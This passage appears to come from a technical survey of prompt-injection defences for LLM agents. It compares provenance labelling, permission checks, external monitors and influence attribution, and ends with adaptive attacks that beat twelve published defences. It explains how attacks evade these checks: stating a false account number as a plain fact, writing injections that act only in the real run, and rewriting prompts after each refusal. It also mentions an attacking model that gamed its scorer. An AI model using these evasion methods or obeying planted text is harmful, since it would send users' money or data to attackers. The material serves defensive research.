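Sometimes the planner needs information from the email. FIDES lets it query a quarantined model whose answer must fit a fixed format, such as yes or no. The label also records the format, because the format limits how much an attacker can convey. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a choice among eight suppliers carries three, which is enough to send a payment to the wrong supplier. A policy may allow one untrusted bit to influence a payment decision but still reject free text. The limit applies to each answer, so ten yes-or-no questions about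 the same email could give its writer up to ten bits of influence.

FIDES stopped every injection on AgentDojo when suitable policies were active. When Costa and colleagues turned the policy checks off, attacks succeeded against every planner, including FIDES, so hiding text wasn't enough on its own. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner using GPT-4o, and 16% more using OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, the added complexity reduced utility by 6.3%.

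### Fields, people and copied values

A system that labels arguments still does not detect when an email persuades the invoice agent to pay a listed supplier early, because every argument in the payment call is trusted.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes CXI, a system that tracks influence on each call an agent makes and on each of the call's protected fields. CXI records what could have affected the decision to make, repeat or schedule a call, and the call runs only if a trusted source authorised that decision. Text that an attacker could have written can reach a protected field only through a typed release, which is a value that trusted code has checked and approved for that one field. For example, trusted code could check the format of an invoice number from an email and release it to the reference field, but the number would have no authority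 anywhere else. Other untrusted text can go in slots for plain data, as when the agent quotes an email in a report. If another agent later reads the report, the quotation counts as untrusted again.

CXI also avoids having one model read everything and write the whole call. With open models, it generates each protected field separately, from a prompt containing only trusted text and values released for that field. With commercial models, the host can control what each request contains but can't inspect the provider's servers, so the evidence is weaker.

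Santos-Grueiro ran 720 AgentDojo episodes and 400 episodes in which agents edited code. The AgentDojo runs produced 199 safe completions across six experimental conditions, and 204 calls passed the full set of checks. Of the coding episodes, 231 were completed safely, 73 produced output that the software couldn't parse, 61 proposed changes without authorisation, and 35 made authorised changes that didn't solve the task. No unauthorised call ran in any of the protected tests. The benefit of the extra tracking is clearer in a smaller suite of 20 attacks, where a simplified version that checked only the provenance of arguments rejected 12 and the full system rejected all 20.

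"Unauthorised" here means contrary to the policy, so a harmful change that the checking code approves doesn't count as a failure. Santos-Grueiro's policies covered 24 tool endpoints with 149 fields, and the first audit found 18 problems, half of them serious. In one kind of problem, a policy accepted ordinary prose as proof of approval.

A company already has rules about who may do what, and Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, use those instead of field-by-field policies. Conflux records every person or agent whose information influenced an action, and allows the action only if all of them have permission to perform it. Write X for the set of people and P(u, a) for "u may perform a". Then

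Permitted(X) = {a : P(u, a) for every u in X}.

Adding someone to X can only shrink the permitted set, just as combining policies can only narrow a boundary. If Ava asks the agent to update a customer record using a report by Ben, both Ava and Ben need permission to update the record.

This rule severely restricts the invoice agent. An outside supplier has no permission to make payments from the company's account, so the agent can't pay anyone once it has read the supplier's email. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt suggest ordering the work to limit such refusals. If the user's request and the company's list contain everything needed for a payment, the agent should pay before opening the mailbox, or read the email in a separate branch. If the payment depends on the email, changing the order doesn't prevent the refusal.

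They prove that no action exceeds the permissions of anyone who influenced it, given five assumptions: every action passes through the check, the records name everyone who had any influence, the software applies the rule correctly, nothing changes between the check and the action, and the set of people is known and not empty. The proof is short because the second assumption takes the hard part of the problem, a complete record of influence, as given.

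In 208 simulated tasks that the agent could complete securely, a cautious record listing everyone who might have written the data led to 35 wrong refusals, while a record of the actual contributors led to none. The cautious record listed an average of 8.62 people per action, compared with 3.08 for the record of actual contributors. A rule that checked only the person making the request allowed all 48 of the test's vulnerable executions. These cases were symbolic and did not involve a language model. The AgentDojo runs only read data, so they provide no evidence about harmful actions.

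### Labels from outside the agent

CaMeL, FIDES and CXI all require developers to rebuild part of the agent, which a company can't do with a closed commercial product. Hempel and colleagues designed KAIROS to leave the agent unchanged. The agent runs inside a small virtual machine, and a monitor outside the machine detects every file change and network request, including those from scripts the agent writes.

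The monitor can't follow a value through the agent, so it compares values. It keeps a list of everything the agent has received from trusted sources. When the agent tries to send a request, the monitor checks whether the recipient, and any other value that controls the action, matches an entry on the list, ignoring capitalization and spaces. It also checks whether confidential data is going to a destination that shouldn't receive it. It then releases, refuses or defers the action.

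A deferred action waits while the agent continues working on a temporary copy of its files, which can produce evidence about whether the action is safe. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent follows a web guide and installs a small script that runs automatically later. The monitor can't determine whether the script is harmless, so it defers the change. When the script runs and tries to send out a private key, the monitor blocks the request, and the script never reaches the real project. A separate language model or a person decides on deferred actions before they become irreversible.

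| AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 | Attack success | Utility without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% |

KAIROS used 17.7% more tokens in runs without attacks and 33.6% more under attack. AgentDojo's tools are simulations, so Hempel and colleagues connected the monitor to them through an adapter. The results in the table therefore test the decision rules but not the virtual machine.

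Comparing values takes little computation but is imprecise. If the agent rewrites a date in another format, the monitor no longer recognises it as trusted and defers the action, which is inconvenient but safe. The same error is dangerous with confidential data, because a reworded secret doesn't match the original and may leak. Hempel and colleagues therefore assume that a hijacked agent doesn't deliberately disguise values. KAIROS can also miss the early payment to a listed supplier, because the monitor releases the payment if the account number and amount match trusted records, without checking who prompted it.

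### When the first label is wrong

Labels spread automatically, so a wrong label on an input carries over to everything derived from it. Most systems label the user's own message as trusted. If the user pastes in a fraudulent letter and asks the agent to deal with it, the letter is labelled as trusted too. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, lists a trusted user request and correctly written policies among CaMeL's assumptions.

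Costa and colleagues allow other labels for user messages, but someone has to choose them. Narisetty and colleagues warn that FIDES, as deployed, trusts data if someone forgets to label it. The 2026 designs reverse this default. KAIROS treats every undeclared source as untrusted, CXI rejects calls with unknown provenance, and Conflux doesn't act if it can't identify an author. This solves the problem of missing labels, but pasted text is correctly labeled as coming from the user even if someone else wrote it. An interface could mark pasted text separately from typed text, but that wouldn't help a user who types in an account number from a forged letter.

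An accurate record of who wrote each message may still omit someone who influenced the result. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe an attacker who controls a message gateway, forwards a genuine message from one colleague, and holds back another that contradicts it. Everything the agent reads is correctly labeled, but the attacker wrote none of it and so doesn't appear in the record. Their theorem doesn't apply in this case unless the records also name whoever controls the gateway.

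### Influence without copying

Suppose the agent plans to pay today if the email is marked urgent and on Friday otherwise. The account, the amount and both dates come from trusted sources. The payment contains nothing from the email, but the email's sender has still chosen the date. This is an implicit flow, in which data affects which steps a program takes without appearing in the result. A system that passes labels along only when data is copied will not record the email's influence on the payment.

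Peters-Gill and colleagues accept a limited version of this, which they call branch steering. Untrusted data can select one of the branches in CaMeL's plan but can't add one. The possible harm depends on the branches. Choosing between two payment dates may not matter much, but choosing whether to pay at all could.

Costa and colleagues guarantee explicit secrecy, which rules out copying confidential data directly to public places but not leaks through which steps the agent takes. Noninterference is stricter and requires that changing the secret data not change anything an outsider can observe. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, because it would in effect ban any tool call with publicly visible effects once the agent had read something confidential. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a noninterference theorem for a small programming language that can express CaMeL's design.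 In its example, the quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an email, and the address keeps its untrusted label, so a policy can check for that label.

Real interpreters also leak through behaviour that such models often leave out. Narisetty and colleagues recount that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two working leaks in their own system, one through an indirect dependency and one through an error that an attacker can trigger. If a step fails only for certain secret values, an observer can learn something about the secret by noticing that the next step never happened. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes the problem partly to Python, where an error can redirect a program in ways that are hard to analyse beforehand. It proposes a purpose-built language with bounded loops, simple conditions and labels as part of the type system. This would make more leaks detectable before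 a plan runs, though an observer could still learn something from how long a step takes.

### When the agent has to act on untrusted text

Some tasks require outside text to affect an action. A user may ask the agent to read an email and, if it proposes a meeting, add the meeting to the calendar. When a new supplier sends its first invoice, the account number has to come from outside the company. Narisetty and colleagues regard these tasks as the deepest open problem for defences of this kind, because nobody can say in general which of them can be made secure.

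Typed answers and typed releases help when the outside text only has to supply a date, a number or a choice from a list. Otherwise, systems usually rely on endorsement, in which the system asks the user to approve the action and approval raises the label. This makes the user a target for persuasion. It also leads to approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them.

The KAIROS results suggest how many approval requests there might be. When Hempel and colleagues made the monitor refuse every action it would otherwise have deferred, utility without attacks fell from 85.1% to 42.7%, with no measurable gain in security. About half of the tasks that KAIROS normally completed therefore depended on approval for an action that the policy couldn't approve by itself. The policy released 83% of actions in these runs on its own. A language model judged the rest and approved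 all but one, which it wrongly refused. A person in the same position would have found that approving was always correct, and so would be poorly prepared to notice an action that should be refused.

Although a language model doesn't tire, the text it reads can mislead it. Hempel and colleagues found that their model sometimes mistook a document's instructions for the user's own when the user had told the agent to follow the document. An operator can write rules that the model is not allowed to override, such as a ban on payments to accounts outside a signed list, but the tests included no such rules. Holding actions also disrupts longer tasks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, those that continued past one held action kept 90% of their utility, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

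Provenance labels can at least make an approval request more informative. When the user is asked to approve a payment of 1,900 euros to supplier B, the system can show that the account number comes from an email received that morning and differs from the one on the supplier list. The user then has a reason to call the supplier on a known phone number before approving.

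## How can one tell which text caused the agent's action?

The usual method of influence attribution is to rerun the step without the suspect text, or with its instructions neutralised, and see whether the agent still proposes the same action. This can catch cases that labels on a call's arguments miss, such as the early payment to a listed supplier.

### Removing one text at a time

Some models report how probable each piece of their output was. Write P(call | C) for the probability that the model proposes a given call when its input is C, and C∖X for the same input without the text X. The influence of X on the call is then

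Δ_X = log P(call | C) − log P(call | C∖X).

A score near zero means the model would have made the call anyway. The probabilities in this table are invented, and the scores use natural logarithms.

| Invented case | P with all text | P without the request | P without the email | Request's score | Email's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The email orders a payment that the user didn't ask for | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 4.50 |
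| The user asks for a payment to a listed account, and the email is irrelevant | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 3.81 | 0.06 |
| The user asks the agent to pay the invoice in the email | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 2.89 | 4.50 |

The email's score separates the first case from the second. In the third case the payment is legitimate, but the email scores as high as in the attack, because the model can't write an account number it has never seen.

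Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities, so a defender sees only whether the call reappears in a rerun. Suppose a legitimate payment has a 70% chance of appearing in any run, with or without the email. A defender who reruns the agent once without the email will wrongly blame the email 30% of the time. Blaming the email only if the payment is absent from all three of three reruns cuts the error rate to 0.3³ = 2.7%, but requires two more reruns.

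Removing one text at a time can also miss the cause when several texts have the same effect. Suppose two emails contain the same false account number. The model proposes the payment with probability 0.90 when both emails are present, 0.88 with only one, and 0.01 with neither. Removing one email gives a score of only 0.02, so neither appears to be the cause, but removing both gives 4.50. Shapley values, a method from game theory, average each text's effect over every combination of the others, and would assign 2.25 to each email. But 20 texts have over a million combinations, too many to test before every payment.

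### Weighing the email against the request

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, built a defence on the comparison in the table. It acts only when the agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending money or a message. Software scores the user's request and each tool result, divides the scores by the length of the agent's output, and flags a tool result if

Δ_result > Δ_request − τ.

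The setting τ controls how strict the check is. At the default of zero, the software flags any tool result that influenced the action more than the request did. Dividing by length doesn't change the outcome at that default, because it shrinks both influences equally, but it keeps other values of τ comparable across calls.

With five emails in the input, the software needs seven probabilities: one for the full input, one without the request, and one without each email. The agent's own provider may not reveal probabilities, so a small open model, Gemma-3-12B, computes all seven in a single batch. The scores therefore describe what Gemma would do. In tests with an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro, the software caught most attacks when the substitute model had more than 8 billion parameters, and nearly all when it had more than 12 billion.

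When the software flags an email, another model rewrites it to remove instructions and keep the facts. The software also blanks out any reasoning the agent wrote after reading the email, since the agent may already have adopted the planted goal. Without this step, average attack success rose from 0.29% to 1.75%. After both steps, the agent proposes a new action, which runs without a second check.

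On AgentDojo with Gemini 3 Pro, three styles of attack succeeded between 5.1% and 8.9% of the time without CausalArmor and at most 0.11% with it. Runs without attacks took 22% longer with the defence. Utility fell from 92.8% to 86.6% on this model and from 89.4% to 82.5% on Claude Sonnet 4, although Kim and colleagues say that CausalArmor preserves it.

They also prove a bound on the probability that an attack succeeds during a task:

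P(success) ≤ T · M · e^−(β+γ).

T is the number of steps and M the number of harmful actions available. β measures how strongly the model prefers the user's action when the untrusted text is gone, and γ measures how much the cleaned text adds to that preference. For 20 steps and five harmful actions, a bound of 1% requires β + γ to be about 9.2, so the model must favour the user's action over each harmful one by about 10,000 to 1 at every step. Kim and colleagues don't measure whether real models reach such margins. The proof also assumes that the cleaning works, which is what an attacker would mainly try to prevent.

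Kim and colleagues ran their adaptive test on DoomArena, a benchmark in which a language model reads the conversation and plants tailored instructions in a shop's product catalogue. Attack success fell from 88.9% to 3.7%, and utility without attacks fell from 73.6% to 71.0%. Nothing in the description suggests that the attacker saw the influence scores or tried to lower them. Kim and colleagues accept that an attacker could in theory spread an instruction across enough texts that no single one stands out. They consider this hard because some passage usually has to state the order that the others lead up to. They also advise operators to keep the scoring model secret, but this provides little security if an attacker can guess the model from a short list of popular ones.

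### Rewriting the email instead of removing it

Removing an email also removes facts that the task may need. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, therefore try to weaken the text's commands while leaving its information in place. Each time the agent proposes tool calls, the defence works as follows:

1. A separate model rewrites the latest tool results. It turns structured data, which can resemble a tool call, into ordinary sentences, and turns orders into reports. "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent." A stricter level also weakens claims that one step is necessary for another.
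2. The agent's own model repeats the step with the rewritten results. The record of its earlier actions stays the same, so that a difference in the new call is unlikely to come from an earlier change of plan.
3. Software looks for each proposed call in the second run. A call fails if its function doesn't appear there and passes if it appears with identical arguments. If only the arguments differ, a judge model decides whether the call still fits the user's request.
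4. Calls that pass run with their original arguments. A call that fails returns an empty result with a warning.

This approximates the difference between two log probabilities, one with the original text and one with its ability to steer the agent removed, but the software checks only whether a call survives. On AgentDojo, none of four standard attacks succeeded against agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. Utility without attacks rose from 57.6% to 67.4% on Gemini and fell from 59.8% to 54.4% on Llama. The rewriting has to be fairly strong. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, 12.2% of attacks succeeded when the structured data was only flattened, and none succeeded when orders were also rewritten as reports.

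The extra rewriting, replay and occasional judging roughly tripled the running time, from 11 to 32 seconds on Gemini and from 14 to 41 on Llama. Long tasks also give the test more chances to reject a legitimate call. If each legitimate call had a 99% chance of passing, a task with 18 calls would finish without a rejection only 83% of the time. Llama's utility fell by roughly 20% on travel tasks, some of which need that many calls, and He and colleagues attribute the drop to this sort of instability.

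AttriGuard's adaptive test was more demanding than CausalArmor's. It used a search program that had information about how AttriGuard worked and which calls it blocked, with up to 200 attempts at each of 61 AgentDojo cases. The program succeeded in four cases on Gemini (6.6%) and six on Llama (9.8%), and raising the limit to 500 attempts on Gemini produced no further successes. With only 61 cases, the Gemini result is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 16%. Every successful attack had the same goal of making the agent visit a particular website. The attacker could present the site as a source of further information, so the attack didn't need a command that rewriting could weaken.

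He et al. exclude tasks in which the user lets untrusted content fully determine the action or value that the attacker wants to control. They dropped 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases for this reason or because the attack affected only the agent's written answer. "Pay the invoice in this morning's email" is a task of the first kind, since the email alone supplies the account number. They argue that attribution is correct in such cases, because the user did delegate the choice, but that it can't verify that the email is genuine.

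### Text that takes effect later

The invoice agent may read a planted instruction at one step and act on it several steps later. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks for this each time a tool returns text. It saves the agent's state and compares up to four trial runs, none of which executes a tool.

| Trial run | User's side of the input | Tool text |
|---|---|---|
| A | The real request | Original |
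| B | An audit question | Original |
| C | An audit question | Suspect passages removed |
| D | The real request | Suspect passages removed |

The audit question asks the model whether the tool text tries to direct the agent. If it does, the model must quote the passage exactly and state the action it calls for, and ordinary code then cuts the passage. The main rule raises an alarm if the pending call in run A disappears in run D and the action revealed by the audit in run B disappears in run C. For the invoice agent, the payment to the new account would have to disappear after the code cut the instruction from the email but left the user's request in place.

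Two further rules use the last three tool returns. One raises an alarm if the agent proposes an action that an earlier audit exposed. The other detects a trend towards control by tool text, but it takes very little evidence to trigger. A step without a usable comparison counts as zero, so the sequence 0, 0, 1 is enough. An alarm of this kind shows that the text contained an order, but not that the order influenced the pending call. The rule is still useful in practice. In a set of longer attacks meant to make agents collect too much data, switching it off raised the number of successful attacks from 7 to 43 out of 48.

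After an alarm, the agent continues with the cleaned text. When Zhang and colleagues made it stop instead, utility on a group of attacked office tasks fell from 92.3% to 55.4%. With AgentSentry, none of the 949 AgentDojo attacks on each of three models succeeded, so the true success rate for similar attacks is below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. On Qwen3-Max, AgentSentry reduced utility without attacks from 85.6% to 80.4% and increased the average running time from 17 to 38 seconds and the average number of model calls from 4.5 to 8.0.

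The result was weaker on longer tasks, where attacks unfolded over 3 to 24 items of outside content and 11 of 96 succeeded. In the adaptive test, Zhang and colleagues designed 36 attacks against specific parts of AgentSentry. Only 19 worked on an undefended agent, and AgentSentry stopped 17 of those. The two that succeeded presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact. The audit found no order to quote, so the software had nothing to remove. An email that states the wrong account number would get past it in the same way.

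Zhang and colleagues also tested the other two defences on AgentDojo. A false alarm here means any intervention in a task without an attack.

| Model | CausalArmor: attacks / false alarms | AttriGuard: attacks / false alarms | AgentSentry: attacks / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.2% / 57.7% | 4.2% / 25.8% | 0% / 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 13.0% / 45.4% | 1.5% / 20.6% | 0% / 5.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 12.0% / 66.0% | 7.3% / 23.7% | 0% / 4.1% |

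These figures come from a competitor that tested different models, so they don't refute the original results. A false alarm in CausalArmor also does less harm than it might seem, because the software cleans the text and lets the agent continue. With GPT-4o, it intervened in more than half of the harmless tasks, but utility fell only from 78.4% to 71.1%. The gap in attack success is harder to explain, and an independent comparison would be useful.

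### Tracing an attack afterwards

An investigator who already has a bad output can take more time than a monitor that has to approve a payment. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) uses attention weights to trace an output back to parts of the input. A language model builds its internal representation of each token by mixing in information from other tokens, and the attention weights set how much each one contributes. The simplest method averages the weights between a passage and the output, but a short instruction in a long email can get lost in the average.

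AttnTrace averages only the highest attention weights in each passage, so that many low weights don't dilute a few high ones. For example, a hypothetical 200-token email in which five tokens have a weight of 0.02 and the rest have 0.0001 would average about 0.0006 over all its tokens. A harmless email in which every token has a weight of 0.0006 would have the same average. Averaging only the top five weights gives 0.02 for the first email and 0.0006 for the harmless one.

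AttnTrace also handles passages that split the model's attention, such as two emails with the same false account number. It draws random subsets of the passages, scores each subset and averages the results. Many subsets contain only one of the two emails, and that email then receives the attention the two would otherwise have shared.

On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, 95% of the passages AttnTrace named were malicious (precision), and it found 95% of the malicious passages (recall). An earlier method called TracLLM scored 80% on both and took over 100 seconds per case, compared with about 10 for AttnTrace. Wang and colleagues report that AttnTrace also withstood an attack optimised against it. They suggest using an open model such as Llama 3.1 8B if the investigator can't see the original model's attention weights. The result shows what Llama attended to, so it would be sensible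 to remove the named passage and run the original agent again.

PromptLocate, a 2025 method by Jia and colleagues, has the narrower aim of finding injected instructions within a text. Wang and colleagues point out that it can't detect planted falsehoods, which contain no instruction, and that it wasn't designed for very long inputs. In a fraudulent invoice, it might find the instruction "pay immediately" but would miss a false account number stated as fact.

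Some of AttnTrace's designers later built AgentWatcher, published in April 2026, which uses attribution while the agent is still running. It picks out the influential text and judges it against explicit rules about prompt injection. If it detects an injection, it cancels the pending tool calls and deletes earlier tool results from the agent's input. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain et al., 2026) compared an agent with and without AgentWatcher on 200 inputs. AgentWatcher reduced attack success from 16% to zero, but also reduced utility from 60% to 28%.

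### When a document should influence the action

Ahad and colleagues argue that this loss of utility points to a basic problem with using influence as evidence of an attack. If a user asks an agent to send money to Alice, the agent may have to use a tool to look up her account number. That number must influence the payment, but supplying it doesn't authorize the tool to choose who gets paid.

To measure the effect, Ahad and colleagues built 24 pairs of cases covering bank transfers, emails, calendar invitations and Slack invitations. Both cases in a pair had the same authorised action, arguments and intended effect, but the user supplied a required value in one and a legitimate tool supplied it in the other. They then subtracted the influence of the untrusted text from that of the user's request, as CausalArmor does, so a lower score makes the action look more like an attack. They reconstructed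 this method from the CausalArmor paper because the code they needed wasn't available.

Moving the account number to the tool lowered the score in all 24 pairs, by an average of 1.18 when Llama computed the scores and 1.01 when Gemma did. An unauthorised version, in which the money went to Mallory, scored lower than the authorised payment that used a tool, by an average of 0.53 with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma. So the score responded to the attack, but on average it responded about twice as strongly to a harmless change in where the account number came from. The pattern was less consistent with Gemma, where the harmless change had the larger effect in 14 of the 24 cases.

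No threshold separated the two groups well.

| Threshold | Scoring model | Authorised actions flagged | Unauthorised actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor's default | Llama | 30 of 48 | 36 of 48 |
| CausalArmor's default | Gemma | 35 of 48 | 44 of 48 |
| Set to avoid all false alarms | Llama | 0 of 48 | 12 of 48 |
| Set to avoid all false alarms | Gemma | 0 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

AgentWatcher's written rules helped in some conditions. When the outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of 24 authorised actions and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones. When the text contradicted the user, it flagged every action, including those that followed the user's request exactly.

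AttriGuard should be less vulnerable to the objection, since its rewriting is meant to keep information and weaken only commands. It allowed every harmless run. But when the input also contained text that contradicted the user, AttriGuard blocked 113 of 240 authorised calls and 87 of 240 unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In 138 of the unauthorised runs, the replay produced exactly the same call, so the call passed without reaching the judge. A likely reason is that the rewriting keeps a false recipient because it is also information, but Ahad and colleagues don't establish the cause.

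A blocked call doesn't determine how the task ends. In complete runs of 14 tasks with contradictory text, AttriGuard reduced unauthorised outcomes from 17 of 70 to 2 of 70. The agent went on to do what the user wanted after 12 of the 13 unauthorised calls that AttriGuard blocked, but after none of the nine authorised calls that it wrongly blocked. Ahad and colleagues also found a bug in the version they tested, which a small patch fixed. If a round of blocked calls left only empty results, calls in the next round could run unchecked, as 18 of 168 privileged calls did.

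The experiment's 24 cases are artificial, the researchers supplied the unauthorised actions instead of waiting for a model to choose them, and the size of the effect could differ in real use. But the direction of the effect follows from the method, because any score based on removing text will rise when the agent needs that text to do its job. Ordinary benchmark tasks showed the same pattern. The user's request had the most influence in 75% of privileged actions when the user had supplied the needed value, and in 17% when the agent had to look it up.

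Ahad and colleagues propose treating influence as evidence and checking authority separately. For the invoice agent, the finance director's signed supplier list would decide whether an account may receive money, and a high influence score would prompt a closer look at payments that the list allows. This might catch the early payment to a listed supplier without blocking every invoice that arrives by email. A defence could also ask the user to confirm a flagged call instead of blocking it, as He and colleagues suggest, although frequent requests would bring back approval fatigue. Ahad and colleagues also want developers to ensure that a block never reduces the checks on later actions, and to report whether the user's authorised action took place as well as whether the task passed. The two measures disagreed in 18 of their 420 complete runs, and in 13 of those the benchmark recorded a success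 although the authorised effect was missing.

### From a passage to a person

These methods identify a passage, or the tool result that contained it. With the harness's records, an investigator might learn that the decisive sentence was in the third email the agent opened that morning. But the sender's address doesn't show who planted the sentence, because someone may have forged the address or broken into the sender's mailbox, or an honest employee may have forwarded an invoice that already contained the instruction. A shared document or a web page with public comments can have many authors, and the model's input may not record who wrote a given line.

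The agent's memory can also hide the email. If the agent summarised the email in a note last week, attribution will point to the note, and only a provenance label or a log can connect the note to the email. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for AgentSentry, which works only if the original source can still be recovered when the planted text takes effect.

A digital signature on the email would narrow the search to people with access to the signing key, including anyone who might have stolen it. For further evidence, the company would have to look outside the agent, at the mail provider's login records, the edit history of any shared document, and the bank's information about who opened the new account.

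## Do these defences hold against an attacker who adapts to them?

Defences that rely on a language model to spot or ignore planted instructions usually fail against an attacker who studies them and keeps trying. Training has made the newest models much harder to fool, but not immune. Monitors made of ordinary code have held up in adaptive tests so far, but those tests were few and weak, and some monitors include a language model that an attacker can also target.

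### Why fixed attacks give flattering results

Developers test most published defences against a fixed set of attacks, such as the template that comes with AgentDojo. They know the attacks in advance, so they can adjust the defence until it works. Once the defence is built, a real attacker who wants money from the invoice agent can read about it, write an email designed to get past it, and write another if the first one fails. Security researchers call this kind of attacker adaptive.

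Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested injections against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no added defence. AgentDojo's injection template never succeeded, while a search program that kept rewriting the injection succeeded in 75% of cases.

Newer models show the same gap in their resistance to jailbreaks, where the user tries to get a forbidden answer. The Italian institute AI4I (2026) made roughly 50,000 attempts on each model with fixed templates, and at most 0.2% worked. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks in which another model rewrote the prompt after each refusal, and those jailbreaks usually took no more than two rewrites.

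An adaptive evaluation has to specify what the attacker knows. Security engineers normally assume that the attacker knows the whole design except the secret keys. This knowledge made a difference when Nasr and colleagues tested MELON, among other defences. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear. On Llama 3.3 70B, a search program given no information about MELON beat it 76% of the time, compared with 95% for attacks designed with full knowledge of the paper and the code. The informed attacks made the injected instruction depend on the agent's current task, so it took effect only in the real run. Attribution methods that rerun the agent need to be tested against this kind of attack, using an informed attacker like the one He and colleagues used on AttriGuard.

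Evaluators also have to specify how much access the attacker has. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the model's weights, those who can see its output probabilities, and those who see only its final output. The invoice agent's attacker might see only whether the money arrives, but could practise on a copy of the agent built from the same commercial model.

Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers plenty of tries and computing power. They argue that if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can beat a defence in 24 hours, the defence doesn't offer the sort of security cryptography does.

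Finally, a success rate can be a share of attempts or a share of scenarios. In Anthropic's browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an adaptive attacker had 100 tries in each environment, and 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the model with improved safeguards. In a sample of 2,200 to 3,200 attacks, that is about 31 to 45 successes. They could all have come from one environment, or the attacker could have succeeded once or twice in every environment, which would be much worse.

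### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Some of these defences add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some use a separate model as a detector, and two rely on keeping a secret from the attacker. They presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

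All the attacks work by repeatedly proposing text, scoring the result, and keeping the best candidates to revise. In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight new candidates per round after reading earlier attempts and their results. A second model scored each candidate from 1 to 10, because a result of "failed" alone doesn't show which candidates are worth revising. Another version used reinforcement learning to update the attacking model itself, which was also given the methods section of each defence's paper.

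The table shows the results of the search on a sample of 80 AgentDojo cases, with up to 800 tries per case. "Fixed" means AgentDojo's standard template. Utility is measured on the whole benchmark, without attacks.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Utility with Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74.2% |
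| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75.3% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73.2% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39.2% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39.2% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72.2% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 58.8% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 57.7% |

The successful attacks didn't need many queries. Among the cases that the search program broke, the median was 14 queries for Gemini with Spotlighting and 110 for GPT-5 Mini with MELON, the highest median of any combination.

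Spotlighting marks sections of the prompt with special delimiters, so it resembles Prompt Fencing without the signatures. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the two models Peh tested fences on, so those tests need repeating against an adaptive attacker.

Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor are detectors. Many of the injections that got past them looked like routine workplace messages, and a detector strict enough to catch these would also flag genuine ones. PIGuard was the hardest to beat, but it cut Gemini's utility by almost half. Narisetty and colleagues describe a similar failure of Attention Tracker, a detector that reads attention weights, as AttnTrace does. It separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks, but it missed 69% of attacks on a different benchmark and all of them after other researchers adapted the attack.

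Training on known attacks didn't help much either. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections, but the search program raised the rate to 96%. Nasr and colleagues point out that image classifiers had the same problem years earlier. Training them on a fixed collection of attacks failed, but generating new attacks against the current model throughout training did protect them, though only against the kinds of attack used.

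Nasr and colleagues say that defences based on prompting add no robustness. On GPT-5 Mini, though, Spotlighting reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to 47%. Some of this drop may be due to chance, since the search ran only once per case and its results vary a lot between runs. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini most of the time.

They also held a contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Each participant wrote an injection, watched the agent's tool calls and tried again. Both the participants and the search program attacked 29 of the scenarios. At least one participant succeeded on each of these, while the program succeeded on 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%. Nobody told the participants which defence they faced, or whether there was one, so they adapted to the tool calls they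 saw rather than to the defence's design.

The success rate per attempt can also be misleading. In the contest, the share of successful submissions against GPT-5 behind the Protect AI detector rounds to 0.0%, yet Nasr and colleagues report that the participants beat every challenge.

The rates for the twelve defences aren't comparable, because the researchers mostly kept each defence's original benchmark. They also left out AgentDojo's banking tasks, which are the closest to the invoice agent's work, because they considered them less realistic. But one reliable adaptive attack is enough to show that a defence isn't robust, and the researchers checked every successful attack by hand. The checks were useful because one attacking model had learned to raise its score by repeating a word many times.

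In early 2025, Zhan and colleagues had already bypassed eight defences for LLM agents, with success rates above 50%. In Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest, more than 800 people sent over 200,000 attacks to a simulated email assistant, and some of the attacks got past its defences.

### What repeated tries achieve

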